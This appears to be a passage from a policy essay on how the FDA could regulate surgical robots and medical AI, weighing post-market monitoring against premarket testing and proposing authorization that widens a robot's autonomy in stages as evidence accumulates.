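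The FDA has tried versions of this before. From 2017 it ran a pilot with nine companies, including Apple and Roche, to test whether it could review a software developer's general practices and then examine individual products more lightly. It concluded in 2022 that such a system would need new legislation. Lenz similarly says that the ideas for monitoring after sale in the August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI may require new legal powers, while those for review before sale seem to fit existing ones. Congress could grant such powers when it renews the FDA's device fee program in 2027, just as it used the 2012 renewal to let companies file De Novo requests directly.

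TEMPO, the current pilot that exempts some digital health products while their makers collect data, covers products for chronic conditions such as diabetes, back pain and depression. It doesn't cover surgical robots. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* says the FDA is also working on frameworks for evaluating how devices perform in ordinary use.

Whether monitoring can replace some advance testing depends on how quickly it detects a problem. Suppose surgeons use the sewing robot in 10,000 operations a year, and a software update raises its rate of serious failure from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, or from 10 failures a year to 30. If hospitals report one in six, which is roughly what the older malfunction figures imply, the FDA gets about five reports that year instead of two. The increase might prompt someone to investigate, but by then the update has caused 20 extra failures.

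If the company instead recorded every failure, it would have five cases after two months, when the update had caused only about three extra failures. Robots are well suited to this because they can log every movement and save the video. Leaks and cancer recurrences appear after the patient leaves the operating room, so the company would also need hospital records.

Someone has to pay for monitoring and take responsibility for it. Groups representing healthcare providers want the FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety of generative AI devices, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026). ATA Action, a telehealth lobby group, also wants manufacturers held accountable and asks for joint federal and state "sandboxes" where companies could try products under relaxed rules (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA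 on Generative AI Medical Devices*). Monitoring has fixed costs that a large company can spread over many robots. CPI's *Beyond the Algorithm* argues that the FDA's growing attention to a product's whole life is already raising barriers to entry and concentrating the market.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the company produces confirming data. This would give companies a strong reason to finish their studies, which a promise to monitor doesn't provide. It would also worry investors, because a robot company could build a factory and then lose clearance for its only product.

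The trade is least risky for software that only gives advice. Even there, Goodman and Morgan (2026) worry in *After FDA’s pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research* that use will grow faster than research after the FDA relaxed its rules on decision support in January. Among robots, the trade makes most sense for machines whose failures are visible and treatable, such as one that draws blood.

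### Widening a robot's autonomy in stages

Under a staged system, the FDA would first authorize a robot for use under close supervision, then let it do more as evidence accumulated. For the sewing robot, the surgeon might at first approve every stitch. If the first 300 operations went well, the robot could sew a whole join while the surgeon watched, and later one surgeon might supervise two operating rooms. The FDA would set in advance the conditions for each step and the results that would send the robot back a step.

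The closest published proposal concerns generative AI. Craven (2026) reports in *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools* that Bakul Patel of Google, who used to run the FDA's digital health center, and David Blumenthal of Harvard want oversight to resemble the training of doctors, with supervised practice and regular reassessment. The stages could be based on a scale already in the FDA's discussion paper, which, as Innolitics describes it, runs from providing information to supervised and then fully autonomous action. The Healthy Technology Act, a House bill introduced in January 2025, would go straight to a later stage by letting an AI system prescribe drugs if both the state and the FDA had authorized it to.

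Companies can already move in steps by filing a new application for each one, as Accuray did with the CyberKnife. A staged authorization would mainly add certainty, because the company and its investors would know beforehand what evidence the next step required. Change plans can't currently provide that certainty if the added autonomy would alter the robot's intended use.

One weakness of testing a robot under supervision is that good results may be poor evidence of how it performs without it. If surgeons correct its mistakes and nobody records the corrections, the software will look better than it is. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a proposal by the law professor Nicholson Price to test medical AI with minimal oversight by clinicians and then audit random samples of its work after sale. That is reasonable for software that reads scans,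 because it can be tested on old cases without affecting anyone. A company would have to test an unsupervised surgical robot on artificial tissue or animals. When testing the robot on patients, the company could at least record every correction and count it as a failure.

The other weakness is commercial, because a company has to survive the first stage, and close supervision can remove the reason to buy its machine, as it did with Sedasys. Aletta has better prospects because one supervisor can already watch three machines, and the FDA could later raise that to six if the injury rate stayed low.

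Staged authorization would therefore favor robots that are already useful under supervision, such as a camera arm that follows the surgeon's instruments. The sewing robot might also qualify if it made operations shorter. The stroke robots that ARPA-H is funding would be harder to authorize in stages, since their main purpose is to treat patients in hospitals that have no specialist to supervise the robot. Their developers could begin in large stroke centers, where specialists are available and the robot is least needed, or have a specialist supervise from another city.
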